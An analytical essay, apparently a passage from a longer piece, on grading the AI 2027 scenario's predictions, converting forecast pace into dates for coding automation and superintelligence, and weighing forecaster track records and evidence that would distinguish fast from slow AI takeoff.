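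*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outside reader around the beginning of October 2025, was more generous. It found the world about one month behind the scenario after six months, or moving at about 83% of the predicted pace.

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%. Progress may have been faster, but the group had also dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Their biggest miss was public concern about AI, which had barely risen in the survey they used. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, and the group thought they would have heard by then if that had happened.

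### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace:

months from April 2025 = months in the scenario / pace

In *AI 2027*, takeoff runs from the beginning of 2027 to the end of it, or from month 21 to month 33. The formula then gives:

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 | 12 months |
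| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 | 20 months |

The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in February they used their newer model to adjust the 65% row. The adjusted forecast had takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

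This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order, and that they will all keep to a single pace from now on. The second assumption already looks doubtful. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September 2026, when the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion. But on a typical path from the model behind *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and Todd's figure of six hours is far below that. Uplift, meaning AI's contribution to progress, had one of the worst scores in February, but after METR's November assessment the forecasters put the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

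The last column of the table is the least reliable, because at a pace of 65% the formula lengthens takeoff from 12 months to 18 without using any evidence about takeoff. Progress in 2025 depended mostly on money, chips and human researchers, while the length of takeoff depends on the strength of the feedback loop. A company whose valuation rises late could still have a very strong loop. Kokotajlo's own median takeoff in February was about one year, half as long as the adjusted calculation gave.

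### Agreeing on the score and not on what it means

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the research benchmarks as people who expected them later. The second group did very slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. If forecasters who expect a fast takeoff had better records than those who don't, that would be some reason to believe them, but this survey doesn't show that they do.

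One reason is that people with different timelines can make the same benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree more about how much a high score shows than about how quickly scores will rise. If both gave a 60% chance to AI reaching 80% on some test and it did, the likelihood ratio between them would be 1, so neither would have reason to trust the other more than before. Lifland might see AI approaching the automation of research, while Erdil might see a system that is good at tidy tasks with quick feedback.

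The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the best attempt so far to connect short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs. In 2022 the institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams. It rewarded them both for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts better. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

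| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who had foreseen it in 2022 would have done well on all four questions. If the first result had already revealed that improvement, the other three should add little, and the right ratio might be nearer 3 to 1 than 65 to 1. The benchmarks in the AI Digest survey have the same problem, since a model that does well on one usually does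 well on the others.

The AI experts did better partly because they were more optimistic about technology, which isn't always an advantage. Climate technology experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

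The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The largest test of this relationship therefore doesn't support the claim that the most accurate forecasters are the least worried, or the most worried. Short-run skill may still matter, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly and few of them concerned AI.

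The tournament also shows how far views about takeoff can differ from views about timelines. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance to AGI by 2100, but less than 3% to the world economy growing by more than 15% in any year before then. Most of them evidently expected AGI without explosive economic growth. Five AI experts put the chance of such growth at 25%, although a larger group of 23 put it at only 5% in a later survey. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AGI would do to the economy.

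### Famous after the fact

Kokotajlo's reputation owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "he got it all right", then notes some exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI also beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted.

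This is impressive, but people looked back at the post *because* it had come true. Suppose that 100 people had published such scenarios in 2021. Ten had real insight and each had a 50% chance of getting most things right, while the other 90 each had a 5% chance of doing so by luck. By 2026, about five insightful people and four or five lucky ones would have been mostly right. A reader who hears only about these successes should raise the probability that any one of them had real insight from 10% to a little over 50%.

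Judging people by forecasts they made after becoming well known avoids this problem. Readers had been watching *AI 2027* since the day it came out, so its grades don't have the problem, though they may have others. The tournament and the AI Digest survey also avoid it because they scored everyone who took part.

### A takeoff will happen once

Even a perfect record of takeoff forecasts would soon run out of material. Imagine that two people have forecast the time from AC to ASI:

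| Length of takeoff | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 50% | 10% | 5 in favour of the first |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Over 3 years | 20% | 60% | 3 in favour of the second |

If takeoff lasts two years, the result won't favour either forecaster, even though they disagreed strongly. If it lasts eight months, the result will favour the first forecaster by a factor of five, which is substantial but could easily be due to luck. A single result also can't show whether someone's 80% intervals are the right width, because an interval from a week to a century would almost certainly contain the outcome, while a well-calibrated forecaster's interval misses it one time in five.

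By then, the answer would be too late to help anyone prepare. More useful evidence has to come from events before or early in a takeoff, to which people who expect different speeds would assign different probabilities.

### Observations that would separate fast from slow

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the chance that, at some point before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", the extra computing power needed to match a newer model using older methods. The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

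The participants then said what they would believe after various test results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would give a probability of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The superforecasters' change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and closes nearly all of the gap between the groups. But both groups thought that beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would reveal little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

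Both the experts and the superforecasters in the study thought a threefold speed-up by 2029 would be unlikely even if AI succeeded at month-long projects. The experts in the study said it would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained sceptical.

Participants also forecast extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups' forecasts didn't converge even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. These figures are rough because there were only 18 participants, whose forecasts sometimes differed by a factor of a thousand or more. But they suggest that people could agree about the speed of AI research and still disagree about how it would affect the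 world.

Experiments on uplift could help with the research half of the question. According to METR's *研究笔记*, a Chinese version of its research notes, the group ran a pilot in November 2026 that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Random assignment avoids relying on people's impressions of their own speed. If METR repeated the experiment with each new model, it could show whether uplift is accelerating, though only on a small, well-defined task.

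A fast takeoff also requires that greater uplift produce better AI without a matching increase in chips. The most telling evidence before AC would therefore be a company whose progress kept accelerating while the computing power for its experiments stayed flat. Progress that levelled off until new chips arrived would favour a slow takeoff, however much code AI was writing. To tell a steady speed-up from an accelerating one, observers would need several successive doublings of uplift, measured the same way each time. Doubling times of five months, then three and a half, then two and a half would point to a fast takeoff, while times of five, six and seven months would point to a slow one.

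The gap between AC and SAR would be the first part of a takeoff that anyone could time directly. A takeoff of under a year would become much more likely if that gap lasted two months, and would be ruled out if it lasted two years.
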